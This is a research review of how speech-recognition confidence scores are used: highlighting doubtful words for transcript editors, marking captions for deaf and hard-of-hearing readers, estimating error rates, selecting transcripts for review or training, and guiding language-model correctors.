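This was a weak test of highlighting. The colour-coded text appeared on a separate line above the editing box, word by word in time with the audio, so more than the colour changed. The researchers had also used the confidence scores to choose the passages, which were mostly low-scoring words, and colours are unlikely to help much when most of the words are doubtful.

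In one version of the same experiment, people had to retype every word while looking at the colour-coded transcript. Retyping took about twice as long as editing and left slightly more errors on average, but it left fewer errors in passages where more than about 20–30% of the words were wrong, probably because people can't skip a word they have to type. For very poor passages, making people attend to every word may work better than highlighting some of them.

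The most encouraging result on speed comes from the editor that Endo and colleagues proposed. In a trial with simulated errors, people who had to correct every mistake were 13% faster with highlighting. The researchers had predicted 46% from a mathematical model, and they did not report whether the 13% gain was statistically significant.

Two other studies are sometimes cited in this debate but provide little evidence about marking. In one, Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) shaded the words of voicemail transcripts according to their confidence scores. Kuhn and colleagues cite this study for a slight improvement in correction accuracy and no change in speed. But Vertanen and Kristensson point out that it did not test shading separately, so any improvement could have come from something else. The shading was also meant to help people read messages quickly by skipping doubtful words, not to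 help them correct transcripts.

Feng and Sears (2004) used confidence scores to help people move through dictated text by voice. Their software placed stopping points at likely errors, so a user could jump close to a mistake with few commands. In simulations, this took slightly fewer commands than evenly spaced stopping points. The user trial did not test evenly spaced points.

### Listening for errors

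People who can't look at a screen need another kind of cue. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) had 48 online participants dictate phrases of five to ten words to Google's recogniser, which had a word error rate of 15%. A computer voice read each result back once, and participants said whether it matched the phrase.

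The researchers compared four ways of reading the results. Two used the confidence score of the whole phrase and treated results that scored below 0.93 as doubtful.

| Playback | Correct answers | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words a minute) | 80% | 4.5 s |
| Everything slowed to 140 words a minute | 76% | 5.4 s |
| Only doubtful results slowed | 85% | 4.9 s |
| Beep before doubtful results, then normal speed | 79% | 5.4 s |

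Only the difference between slowing doubtful results and slowing everything was significant (p = 0.002), and the study's 12% relative improvement comes from that comparison. Most devices speak at normal speed, so a designer would care more about the gain over normal speed, from 80% to 85%, which could be chance (p = 0.1). That gain was about as large for ordinary phrases as for phrases with rare words such as names.

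Listeners may have got many of the answers right from the cue alone. In a pilot study with 12 people, the threshold flagged 85% of the results that contained an error and left 75% of the error-free ones unflagged. If it worked equally well in the main study, someone who ignored the words and reported an error whenever the voice slowed down would have been right 75–85% of the time, which is about as good as listening carefully at normal speed. The listeners who heard slowed results did at least that well, so they may have combined the cue with what they heard.

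However, the beep carried the same information and did not help. Slowing everything did not help either, though it might have given people more time to listen when they needed it. The differences are small enough that chance could explain this pattern.

After recognizing that a phrase contains an error, people must also locate it. Across all four versions, participants correctly located 49% of the errors, including 62% of the dropped words but only 2% of the inserted ones. They probably noticed missing words more easily than someone checking another person's speech would, because they knew what they had said.

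All the participants were sighted native English speakers. An earlier study that Nowrin and Vertanen cite found no significant difference between blind and sighted people in identifying errors by ear (42% and 38%), so experience with computer voices may not be enough to make errors easy to hear. But that study did not test confidence cues, and blind listeners might use them differently.

### Why the gains can cancel out

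Vertanen and Kristensson suggest that their participants trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words carefully. If so, underlining shifts people's limited attention from unmarked words to marked ones, and whether that helps depends on how many of the errors are marked.

Suppose marking raises the chance of finding a marked error by g percentage points and lowers the chance of finding an unmarked one by l points. If a share r of all errors have a mark, then

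change in errors found = r × g − (1 − r) × l

The change is zero when r = l / (g + l). In the 2008 experiment, g and l were both 11 points, so the change is zero when half the errors are marked. Current scores have about that recall, averaging 0.52 in the nine-system comparison.

The formula roughly fits the experiment it came from. Unmarked errors made up 3.4% of the words, and the WER was 8.5%, so about 60% of the errors were underlined. The formula gives 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 11 = 2.2 points, close to the observed gain of 3. This checks the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, because the calculated and observed gains come from the same data.

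The result depends heavily on the loss, which is the least certain number. The table shows how many percentage points the share of errors found changes by if the gain on marked errors is 11 points. The first three rows use the lowest recall in the nine-system comparison, Whisper's recall, and the highest recall.

| Errors with a mark | No loss on unmarked errors | Loss of 11 points | Loss of 24 points |
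|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | +4.0 | −3.1 | −11.4 |
| 54% | +5.9 | +0.9 | −5.1 |
| 64% | +7.0 | +3.1 | −1.6 |
| 80% | +8.8 | +6.6 | +4.0 |

The 2008 data are compatible with all three columns. Marking with current scores is worthwhile if there is no loss, but does harm even with the best current service if the loss is 24 points. One experiment with 16 people can't show which column is right. Its participants were also checking their own dictation, so they may have noticed unmarked errors more easily than an editor would.

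The timings don't fit the explanation perfectly. If people had stopped checking the unmarked words, they should have finished sooner, but they took 0.7 seconds longer per transcript. They may have spent the saved time looking at the marked words, including the correct ones. The time difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence either way.

Counting dropped words makes the calculation less favourable, because the recall figures leave them out. They accounted for nearly 40% of the errors in Harrington and colleagues' transcripts of spontaneous speech. Even with perfect word scores, highlighting could then mark only about 63% of the errors. If people found 11 percentage points more of the marked errors and 11 points fewer of the unmarked ones, they would find only 3 points more overall. Marking possible gaps could raise that limit, but current predictors of dropped words miss many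 of them.

The formula also gives every error equal weight. If marks help an editor find three more cases of "a" for "the" but lead the editor to miss one "didn't" that should be "did", the transcript has fewer errors but may be more misleading than it would have been without the marks.

### Would better scores help?

Vertanen and Kristensson think that highly accurate scores would probably help people find more errors, and Suhm and Myers expect perfect highlighting to speed up correction. This must be true in the extreme case, because if a program marked every error and nothing else, an editor could fix the marked words and ignore the rest.

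Better detection is also possible. Parashar and colleagues tested their trained detector on four collections of meetings and dinner-party conversations. With the threshold set so that half the marked tokens were errors, the detector found between 37% and 80% of the errors, depending on the collection, while an entropy score found between 24% and 50%. If the gain and the loss are again 11 points each, the entropy score would at best break even, and the detector's results would range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7.

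These figures probably overstate what an editor would get, because the test left out errors that remain even with a close microphone, such as mix-ups between words that sound the same.

As the scores improve, editors may miss more of the unmarked errors, because people who learn that marks are usually right have good reason to look less carefully at everything else. Suppose a program marks 90% of errors, and an editor finds 92% of the marked ones, as in the 2008 experiment, but no longer reads the unmarked words. The editor then finds 0.9 × 92% = 83% of all errors, about the same as the 81% that people found with no marks.

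But the editor would have finished much sooner, so the main benefit of better scores could be saved time rather than more accurate transcripts. That would be worthwhile for meeting notes. A hospital that wants fewer errors in its records would gain little unless its staff still read the unmarked text.

Reducing false alarms could also matter more than the formula suggests. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiment, people rated heavy marking as less correct and no longer favoured the marked errors. A score that better distinguishes errors from correct words could flag the same number of errors with fewer marks, which might keep the gain on marked errors high.

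### What a decisive trial would vary

The most useful trial would mark each error for a random half of the participants and leave it unmarked for the rest, so that any difference in how often the two halves correct it would come from the mark. Adding a group that sees no marks at all would show how much more often people overlook the same errors when only other words are marked.

Researchers could also choose which words to mark themselves instead of relying on a recogniser's scores. One group might see marks on 50% of the errors, another on 70% and another on 90%, with either few or many false alarms at each level. The results would show how good scores have to be before marking helps, and whether people become less careful as the marks improve. Researchers would still need to test marks based on real scores, because those miss particular kinds of error rather than a random selection.

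Other conditions that could change the answer include:

- **Replay and time pressure.** A mark is worth more if the editor can click on it and hear the word again. Participants should work both with and without a time limit.
- **Kind of error.** The transcripts need enough wrong names, numbers and negations to report them separately, along with dropped words and invented text.
- **Practice.** Some of Kuhn and colleagues' participants stopped paying attention to the marks within a three-minute transcript. Over weeks of work, professional editors might learn to ignore them, or come to rely on them too much.
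- **The reader's knowledge.** People who check their own dictation know what they said, while a doctor approving a note may remember the consultation only roughly.

The trial should count correct words that people change into wrong ones, as well as the errors they fix. Hernandez, Luna and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors*, plan to do this in a study of French and Spanish speech. They will classify each decision as a useful repair, a correct word left alone, a missed error or a harmful change. Their interface offers alternative wordings for doubtful passages, sometimes with small pictures. The study will not show the effect of marking alone, because none of the three versions they plan to compare has marks without alternatives.

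A decisive trial would also need far more people than the earlier ones. If results vary as much as they did in 2008, it would need about 160 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an overall gain of three points. Fewer would be enough if each person corrected more text, which would also let the researchers see whether the effect of the marks wears off.

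## What confidence markings do for people who read captions

Experiments have not shown that confidence markings help people understand captions. In the largest study, most deaf and hard-of-hearing participants preferred plain captions after trying marked ones, although many had liked the idea beforehand. A much smaller study suggests that some readers would rather see reliable words stand out than doubtful ones.

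### Reading is a different task from correcting

A deaf person reading live captions usually can't replay the audio or fix the text, as an editor can, and has very little time to read. *Evaluating the Benefit of Highlighting Key Words in Captions*, by Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth, reports that captions usually stay on screen for two to four seconds. At a typical speaking rate of 180 words a minute, that is enough time for 6 to 12 words. The reader may also be watching the speaker's face, slides or an interpreter.

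A reader who notices a mark can ignore the word, guess what the speaker said, or ask the speaker to repeat it. Many deaf people have practice at guessing. In *Improving Deaf Accessibility to Web-based Multimedia*, Shiver (2013) notes that lip-readers can recognise only about 30% of words by sight and have to work out the rest. Shiver therefore expected them to make good use of confidence scores.

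Marking doubtful words draws readers' eyes to the words they can rely on least, so a program can instead emphasise the words that are probably right. In the earlier 1,000-word example, underlining the 100 low-scoring words could lead readers to doubt 50 correct ones, while putting the 900 high-scoring words in bold could lead them to trust 36 wrong ones. Both versions contain the same information, but readers may use it differently. Bold type stops standing out when it covers 90% of the text, so bolding the high-scoring words probably suits poor transcripts better than good ones.

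### Putting the reliable words in bold

*Qualitative investigation of the display of speech recognition results* (Piquard-Kipffer, Mella and colleagues, 2015) compared the two approaches for a portable device that would help deaf shop workers understand customers. The recogniser had to be small enough to run on the device, and only about 70% of the words it produced for radio and television programmes were correct.

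Ten deaf French adults each took part in several two-hour sessions. They played an employee in a do-it-yourself shop and read transcripts of a customer's questions, without sound or lip-reading. They then put each sentence in their own words so the interviewer could check whether they had understood it.

One display showed the doubtful words in red and the others in black. Another showed all words in blue, with the probably correct ones in bold. All ten participants preferred the bold version, both when the marks were perfectly accurate and when they came from the recogniser's actual confidence scores. They said it drew their attention to words they could use to work out the meaning.

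The researchers also tried respelling doubtful words by sound. When the recogniser turned "combien" ("how much") into "qu'on bien", for example, the display could show "kon byin", which hides the misleading word boundaries and lets the reader sound out the phrase. Eight of the ten participants preferred the respellings. The other two mainly used French Sign Language and did not know the sounds of French well enough to benefit, so they chose normal spelling, though it did not help them much either.

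Kuhn and colleagues cite this study as evidence that highlighting correct words improved readers' confidence and comprehension. But that improvement was self-reported by ten people in interviews, and the study's paper gives no comprehension scores. The two displays also differed in colour and type style, so some participants may simply have preferred bold blue text to red.

All the participants found it hard to remember that the marks could be wrong, especially when a sentence seemed to make sense. This is a serious risk with bold type, which can make a plausible error look trustworthy. If the recogniser drops a "not", the reader may see a false sentence entirely in bold.

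### Tests of comprehension

Two experiments measured how much people understood with and without confidence markings. Neither found a significant difference.

Shiver and Wolfe (2015), in *Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia*, showed 95 deaf and hard-of-hearing people four silent news videos, each with a different style of caption. In the marked version, words with high scores were white and words with lower scores were darker. After each video, the participants answered questions about the story, and they could replay the video as often as they liked. Shiver's dissertation gives the detailed results:

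| Captions | Story | WER | Questions answered correctly | People who found it easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, coloured by confidence | Bear sightings | 20% | 71% | 19 |
| Automatic, plain | Eagles | 12% | 69% | 44 |
| None | Mushrooms | – | 56% | 0 |
| Corrected by hand | Antarctica | 0% | 62% | 32 |

The two-point difference between coloured and plain captions could easily be chance. It is also hard to interpret because each story had the same caption style for every viewer. The bear story may have had easier questions, or the colours may have made up for its higher error rate.

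Other results suggest the test was not very sensitive. People answered 56% of the questions correctly with no captions or sound, and Shiver notes that common knowledge was enough to answer some of them. Participants also did worse with perfect captions than with automatic ones, though the difference was not significant. The perfect captions lacked punctuation and capitals, which several people complained about, and always came last, when participants may have been tired.

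In 2004, Vemuri, DeCamp and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, but with people who could hear (*Improving Speech Playback Using Time-Compression and Speech Recognition*). The 34 participants listened to 38 short clips from conference talks at up to 3.5 times the original speed while a transcript appeared on screen. The software chose the type of transcript for each clip at random. In one type, words with higher scores were brighter. The scores measured how well each word matched the sound. They were not confidence scores, according to the recogniser's documentation, but words with higher scores were more often right.

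Participants answered 62% of the questions correctly when the brightness varied and 57% when it was uniform. With about 258 answers in each condition, the true effect could range from a slight loss to a gain of about 13 points. Participants answered 68% correctly with a perfect transcript and 47% with the audio alone.

The whole advantage came from the slower clips. At up to 2.25 times the original speed, people answered about 82% of the questions correctly with varying brightness and 71% with uniform brightness. At higher speeds, the figures were about 43% and 46%. Perhaps people can use such cues only when they have enough time to read. However, the data could be split in many other ways, and the effect of transcript type did not vary significantly with speed.

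The recogniser's word error rate averaged 42%, far higher than that of most captions today. Some participants judged a transcript within a few seconds and, if it was bad, looked away and relied on the audio. Deaf readers can't do this, so the results may not apply to them.

### What readers say they want

The largest study of readers' preferences is *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth, 2017). It used videos that imitated one-to-one business meetings, with automatic captions that had an average WER of 23.2%. In a pilot, 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing people compared 12 caption styles, which included bold type, colours, different font sizes and removing words with low confidence scores. Some styles marked low-confidence words and others marked high-confidence words. *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition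 for Captioning One-on-One Meetings* (Berke, Kafle and colleagues, 2017) reports that the pilot, which also included 11 hearing students, produced no significant results but helped the researchers design the main study.

In the main study, 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people saw captions with no marks and captions with low-confidence words in italics, underlined, or in bold yellow. They said whether they liked each style, rated how helpful it was, and ranked all four. Plain captions got significantly higher preference scores than each marked version, and 86.4% of participants ranked them first. None of the versions emphasised reliable words, so the result doesn't contradict the ten French readers' preference for bold type.

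Distraction was the most common complaint, with 32 mentions. Participants found it harder to follow the conversation when they had to read marked captions and watch the other person at the same time. Thirteen were reluctant to use an unfamiliar style and preferred the style they knew from television. But some said the marks made them more aware of errors and helped them understand how speech recognition works.

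Participants also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although the error rates were the same. Berke and colleagues did not establish whether this made the participants' judgement better or worse. A reader who believes captions with a 23% error rate are nearly perfect ought to trust them less, but one who already doubts them may stop reading useful text.

Participants in Shiver's experiment also liked the idea more than the result. After watching the coloured captions, 68 of the 95 disagreed that the colours had helped them understand the story, and only 12 agreed. But at the end, 73 said they would want colours to show possible errors in automatic captions. At least 46 people must therefore have wanted colours despite disagreeing that the ones they saw had helped. They may have wanted a better design, or imagined marks that are always right.

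People also liked the plain automatic captions significantly more than the coloured ones, but the coloured captions contained more errors, so the colours may not be the reason. The perfect captions scored as low as the coloured ones, which suggests that punctuation and capitals matter a lot to readers.

Readers in these experiments couldn't ask the speaker to repeat a doubtful word, and prompting them to ask may be the best use of a mark in a real meeting. Seita, Albusays and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Changes in Speakers who are Automatically Captioned in Meetings*, studied live conversations in small groups, with 12 hearing and 9 deaf or hard-of-hearing people. One version of the captions put low-confidence words in underlined italics, but the study examined how captions change the way hearing people speak, not how much the readers understood.

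### How much marking readers accept

Captions can have marked words without annoying people. Kafle and colleagues underlined important words instead of doubtful ones, so their results show how much marking readers will tolerate but don't show whether confidence scores are useful.

In two preliminary studies, each with six deaf or hard-of-hearing people, underlining was the most popular of seven marking styles and bold was a close second. Capital letters and changes in font size were among the most distracting. Italics were not very distracting but were harder to read. When the researchers varied the share of underlined words between 5% and 35%, participants found captions easiest to read at 5% and easiest to follow at 15%.

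The main study had 30 participants, who watched short lecture videos with and without underlining on about 15% of the words. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the underlined captions 4.1 for ease of reading and the plain ones 3.5. They also said the underlined captions took less mental effort. The researchers didn't test comprehension because, they say, comprehension questions had been worse than other types at revealing differences between captions in earlier work.

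Readers in the 2017 study rejected underlining, among other styles, so the underline itself is probably not the problem. Its meaning may matter more. Underlining key words shows a hurried reader where to look, while underlining doubtful words draws attention to words that may be correct. The videos also differed, since viewers of a lecture don't have to respond to another person.

### Whether the older results apply to today's captions

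The share of wrong words affects how many marks a reader sees:

share of words marked = share of words that are wrong × recall / precision

In the nine-system comparison, recall and precision were both around 0.5, so a program would mark about as many words as the recogniser gets wrong. If 23% of the words are wrong, it marks about 23% of the text, or two to three words in a ten-word caption, well above the 5–15% that readers accepted in the lecture study. If 6% are wrong, which is realistic for clear conversation today, it marks roughly one word in every two captions, so the markings should be less distracting with current recognisers.

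Fewer errors don't necessarily make the marks more useful, however. About half of the marked words would still be right. Shiver suspected that even at a WER of 20%, the captions may have been good enough for people to manage without the colours. If so, the benefit would be smaller still at 6%. But the remaining errors are often plausible words that a reader without sound can't recognise as wrong, so a correct warning could be more useful than it was in 2015.

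The older results remain most relevant where captions are still poor, such as in noisy rooms. Some of the objections don't depend on the error rate. People who are used to plain television captions may dislike any change. In live captions, unlike those on recorded videos, scores for the newest words are provisional, so marks could appear and disappear while someone is reading. Showing marks only on final text would avoid the flicker but delay the warning.

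Very few studies seem to have tested confidence markings with people who use current live captions, caption glasses or meeting software. In their 2025 review, Kuhn and colleagues describe the evidence for such markings as limited, and their own experiment tested people correcting transcripts rather than reading captions. Until someone tests the markings with caption readers, it makes sense for caption software to leave them off by default and let users turn them on.

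A new test would also need to measure whether marks keep readers from believing caption errors. Suppose the speaker says "the meeting is at four fifteen", and the caption reads "the meeting is at four fifty" with "fifty" underlined. An ordinary comprehension test would give no credit for either "I'm not sure" or a confident "four fifty", even though the unsure reader knows to check the time and the confident one will arrive 35 minutes late.

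## Using scores to estimate error rates, select recordings for review and guide automatic correction

Confidence scores can also be useful without being displayed. A program can add them up to estimate how many errors a transcript contains, use them to choose transcripts for a person to check, or pass them to a language model that corrects the text. Some of these uses have worked better than highlighting, but most become less reliable on speech that differs from the recordings used to tune them.

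### Estimating errors without a reference transcript

If scores are calibrated, a word scored 0.90 has a 10% chance of being wrong, so it adds 0.1 to the expected number of errors. The estimate for a whole transcript is

estimated errors = Σ (1 − c)

In the earlier 1,000-word example, the original scores give an estimate of 48 errors (900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.30), while the recalibrated scores give 86, the true number.

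Neither estimate includes dropped words, which have no score. Someone with a labelled sample can measure how many words the recogniser usually drops per 1,000 and add that number to either estimate. This works only if the new recordings are about as difficult as the sample.

Error rates estimated from confidence scores are much more precise for long recordings than for short ones. If the scores are calibrated and average 0.90, a ten-word sentence will contain one error on average, but it could easily contain none or three. A 1,000-word transcript will contain 100 on average, and usually between about 80 and 120 if errors occur independently. Real errors tend to cluster, which widens that range, but chance still matters far less than in a single sentence. This helps explain why Kuhn and colleagues found that scores tracked the quality of whole transcripts better than the correctness of single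 words.

Averaging over more words cannot remove a bias that all the words share. If background noise makes every score 0.05 too high, the estimate for 1,000 words will be 50 errors too low. The scores may still rank recordings correctly. If two recordings have true error rates of 8% and 15%, the same bias gives estimates of 3% and 10%, which keeps them in the right order. The ranking can be wrong when the bias differs between recordings, for example because only one of them is noisy.

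### Models that predict the error rate

Researchers can also train a model to predict the WER directly instead of adding up word scores. *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text* (Park, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, Fe-WER, which averages numerical representations of the audio and the transcript over the whole recording and feeds them to a small network. On TED talks, its typical error was 14% smaller than an earlier estimator's, and it ran about 3.4 times as fast.

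Such a model can fit one recogniser or one kind of speech too closely. *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation* (2024) describes estimators designed to work with any recogniser. On average they beat Fe-WER on meetings and phone calls, which were unlike their training speech, but results on newspaper text read aloud were mixed.

Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, ran a second good recogniser on the same audio and calculated a stand-in WER, using the second recogniser's output as the reference. They also measured how similar the audio and the transcript were in meaning. A regression model then estimated the WER from these two numbers. They trained the model on nine public datasets at a time and tested it on four kinds of speech it had not seen. Each cell in the table gives the actual WER followed by the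 estimate.

| Speech | Whisper large-v3 | Canary 1B | Parakeet TDT 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy audiobooks | 4.6% / 5.9% | 4.1% / 6.4% | 3.4% / 6.0% |
| Medical consultations | 18.7% / 12.0% | 16.2% / 13.4% | 13.5% / 13.2% |
| Accented parliamentary speech | 19.2% / 18.1% | 23.2% / 12.1% | 17.9% / 10.2% |
| Simulated air traffic control | 64.7% / 73.9% | 30.4% / 35.5% | 28.3% / 35.7% |

The estimates clearly separate easy speech from hard speech, but they are much less reliable for choosing between recognisers. On medical consultations, Whisper had the highest WER of these three but the lowest estimated WER. The paper says its estimates are always within ten percentage points and reports a gap of 1.1 points for Canary on accented speech, but its own figures for that case differ by 11.1 points.

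Nearly all the information came from the second recogniser. In one test on unfamiliar speech, the estimated number of wrong words was off by 1.07 on average. Without the second recogniser this rose to 3.33, while leaving out the similarity measure made no real difference. If both recognisers make the same mistake, the method counts the word as right because they agree.

In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) predict reliability before transcription. They trained a small classifier on the internal representation of sound in Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. The classifier sorts recordings into four classes by predicted WER: no errors, up to 10%, 10–30%, and above 30%. For training examples, they mixed clean audiobooks with noise or music and searched for the noise levels at which the model's WER moved from one class to the next.

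The classifier's F1, averaged over the four classes, was 81% on familiar kinds of recording and 78% on recordings with new speech, noises and rooms. The average token probability scored 66% on both, and no earlier method, including a version of Fe-WER, beat this on the new recordings. Asking Qwen2-Audio whether it could reliably transcribe a recording worked badly because it usually answered yes.

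The small drop on new recordings is encouraging, but both tests used clear read speech with added noise. The researchers also removed recordings that the model transcribed poorly even without noise, so the results provide little evidence about accents or specialist vocabulary.

### Accepting some transcripts and checking the rest

A company with thousands of recordings may want to accept the most reliable transcripts automatically and have people check the others. A stricter confidence threshold lets fewer errors through but gives people more transcripts to check.

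A passage can have a high average score and still be likely to contain an error. Suppose every word in a ten-word sentence has a calibrated score of 0.98. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole sentence is right is 0.98^10, or about 82%. For a 100-word passage with the same scores, it is about 13%. Errors tend to cluster, which makes the true figures somewhat higher, but a program that should accept only error-free text still needs to work with short segments.

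Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, tested ways to select reliable transcripts without confidence scores, using Dutch and English recordings of schoolchildren. For children reading aloud, they accepted a transcript only if it exactly matched the text the child was supposed to read. For dialogue, they asked GPT-5 whether the transcript contained repetitions, strange words or other oddities. A stricter version of each rule also required the same text from two recognisers, the standard Whisper large-v2 and a smaller Whisper model retrained on child speech.

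The table shows the share of utterances that each rule accepted and the share of accepted utterances that contained at least one error. The columns for one recogniser use the retrained Whisper.

| Speech | Errors without selection | Accepted, one recogniser | Errors | Accepted, two recognisers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, read | 24.3% | 42.1% | 2.8% | 26.6% | 1.7% |
| English, read | – | 65.9% | 1.8% | 55.9% | 1.6% |
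| Dutch, dialogue | 24.7% | 79.4% | 11.1% | 40.5% | 2.6% |
| English, dialogue | 42.8% | 51.4% | 16.6% | 21.0% | 2.0% |

With two recognisers, at least 97.4% of accepted transcripts were right (the precision) for all four kinds of speech, but this required more manual checking. Of the 578 utterances in the Dutch dialogue, the looser rule accepts about 459, including 51 with errors, and leaves 119 for a person to check. The stricter rule accepts 234, including six with errors, and leaves 344. The checker therefore has to listen to 225 more utterances to catch 45 more faulty ones, or five for each. The extra checking is worthwhile for a medical record but perhaps not for a searchable archive.

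The English reading result is less impressive than it looks. Those recordings had no manual transcripts, only a human judgement of whether the child had read the text correctly. 93.3% of the readings were judged correct, so accepting the original text for every recording would have been right 93.3% of the time.

The accepted transcripts are also a biased sample. More than half of the Dutch reading recordings contained a reading mistake, and matching against the intended text rejects every one of these that the recogniser transcribes correctly. A researcher who studied only the accepted transcripts would conclude that the children rarely misread the text. GPT-5 similarly tends to reject correct transcripts of ungrammatical speech, which may be the ones a language teacher wants to see.

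In their companion study, *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers and colleagues used 1,550 Dutch reading recordings to compare ways of combining three retrained recognisers. The counts for the combined rules are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Accept a transcript if | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Left to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| any of the three matches the text | about 706 | about 27 | about 844 |
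| the best single recogniser matches it | 651 | 11 | 899 |
| all three match it | about 431 | about 3 | about 1,119 |

Some of these children may also appear in the training recordings, which would make the results look better than they should. But the best recogniser also did well on a separate, much noisier collection, where only three of the 424 transcripts it accepted (out of 2,343) were wrong, despite a WER of about 70%. So a poor recogniser can still be useful for selection when there is strong outside evidence, such as a known text, though it accepts far fewer recordings (18% here).

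Most recordings have no reference transcript to measure errors against. *Efficient Data Selection for Domain Adaptation of ASR* (2025) used a classifier to separate meeting segments with a low WER from those with a high WER. The classifier kept 95% of the low-WER segments but also 27% of the high-WER ones. This reduced the share of high-WER segments from 28% to about 10%, so the selected segments still need checking where accuracy matters.

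Whatever rule is used to accept transcripts, a person should regularly check a random sample of the accepted ones, because otherwise nobody will notice if the rule stops working. If 300 randomly chosen transcripts contain no errors, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all accepted transcripts contain any.

### Selecting transcripts for training

Developers use the same kind of selection to choose automatic transcripts on which to train a recogniser. Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, tried it on police radio from Baltimore and Chicago. They compared Whisper's own scores, discarding transcripts with an average log-probability below −1, with a language model that judged whether a transcript was plausible for police radio in that city. A perfect filter, which used human transcripts to keep only those with a WER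 of at most 20%, served as the upper limit. These are the results for Whisper large-v3:

| Filter | Baltimore: hours kept | WER | Chicago: hours kept | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 41% | 23.9 | 62% |
| Average log-probability | 23.1 | 40% | 22.5 | 41% |
| Language model | 15.8 | 34% | 16.3 | 32% |
| Perfect filter | 6.3 | 9% | 7.3 | 14% |

The evidence is too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that Whisper's scores can't separate good transcripts from bad ones on this speech. They tried only Whisper's default threshold, which is so low that almost everything passes, and a stricter one might have worked better. In Chicago, discarding just 1.4 hours cut the WER by a third, probably because those transcripts contained long stretches of invented text. The result does show that a default threshold can be useless on unfamiliar speech.

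The language model has a different weakness, since it can only assess whether a transcript is plausible. When the researchers repeated the cycle of transcribing, judging and retraining, the language model accepted more transcripts each time, but the accepted transcripts became less accurate overall. Retraining may have led the recogniser to produce text that sounds more like police radio but isn't always correct.

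Selecting training transcripts by confidence score may not be worth the lost data. In *StreamHear* (2026), developers adapted a recogniser to company earnings calls, then trained a second recogniser on the highest-scoring 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its transcripts. The full set always gave the best results. On one test set, the WER was 6.63% with the full set and 6.92% with the top quarter. The scores may still have ranked the transcripts well, because a recogniser can learn from a transcript that is mostly right, whereas any error could matter to a lawyer relying on it.

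### Automatic correction and the damage it does

A language model can correct many recognition errors from context, but it can also replace correct words with more likely ones. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, measured the two effects separately. Ignoring inserted words,

reduction in WER = (words repaired − words damaged) / words in the reference

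Word error rate (WER) reflects only the net effect of correction, so it barely changes when a corrector repairs 30 words and damages 29. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, corrected Whisper's transcripts of English medical dictation without the audio, the WER stayed at about 16%, but the model introduced errors into 14% of the transcripts that had been perfect.

Gemini also introduced errors into its own correct transcripts, in 13–32% of them without the audio, depending on the dataset, and 1–3% with it. In one case it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", which is equally plausible from the text alone. Some of the changes affected only spelling, and the instructions differed between the runs with and without audio, so the audio may not explain the whole difference. A second model, Voxtral, rarely changed anything and did not show the same pattern.

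Confidence scores can give a text-only corrector some of the missing information about the sound. The simplest way is to send it only doubtful sentences. Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems*, sent GPT-3.5 every sentence in which Whisper had scored at least one word below 0.7:

| Whisper version | Sentences sent | WER before | WER after |
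|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 87% | 8.13% | 6.55% |
| Medium | 64% | 4.27% | 3.42% |
| Large-v3 | 53% | 2.78% | 2.86% |

These are clean audiobooks, on which the large model makes few mistakes. The filter still sent more than half of its sentences to the language model, which could then introduce errors into many correct ones. GPT-4 worsened the large model's transcripts more than GPT-3.5 did, raising the WER to 3.21%. Today's language models may introduce fewer errors, but a filter that selects half of all sentences offers little protection against a model that often wrongly changes correct ones.

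### Giving the corrector a score for each word

Hernandez and colleagues included each word's score in the text they gave their corrector, a version of Llama 3.1. For example, it might receive "how" with a score of 1.00, "many" with 0.85 and the non-word "rafelles" with 0.61, and should return "how many refills". They trained it on 130,000 pairs of automatic and correct transcripts of speech by people with Parkinson's disease. For comparison, they trained the same model without scores and also tested it with filters that sent it only low-scoring sentences.

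The evaluation used three test sets. The first contains sentences that many participants read aloud, the second contains spontaneous speech and commands specific to each person, and the third, TORGO, is a separate collection of speech from people with conditions such as cerebral palsy. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for transcripts from NVIDIA's Parakeet model.

| Correction | Shared sentences | Individual and spontaneous speech | TORGO |
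|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.64% | 9.94% | 10.83% |
| Language model without scores | 4.69% | 10.56% | 20.01% |
| Only if the sentence score is low | 8.08% | 9.94% | 10.73% |
| Only if any word score is low | 4.55% | 9.87% | 10.73% |
| Language model with word scores | 4.95% | 9.48% | 10.58% |

On TORGO, correction without scores nearly doubled the WER, while correction with scores lowered it slightly. On the shared sentences, the model without scores did a little better. This makes sense because the training data contained many of the same sentences, so replacing odd words with familiar ones was usually right, and a high score sometimes kept the model from making a good correction.

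The same habit did harm on new material. The model without scores changed the correct "teased" to "asked", perhaps because forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in its training data and forms of "tease" only seven. The recogniser had given "teased" a score of 0.99. A corrector should replace a word only if

chance that the new word is right > chance that the original is right

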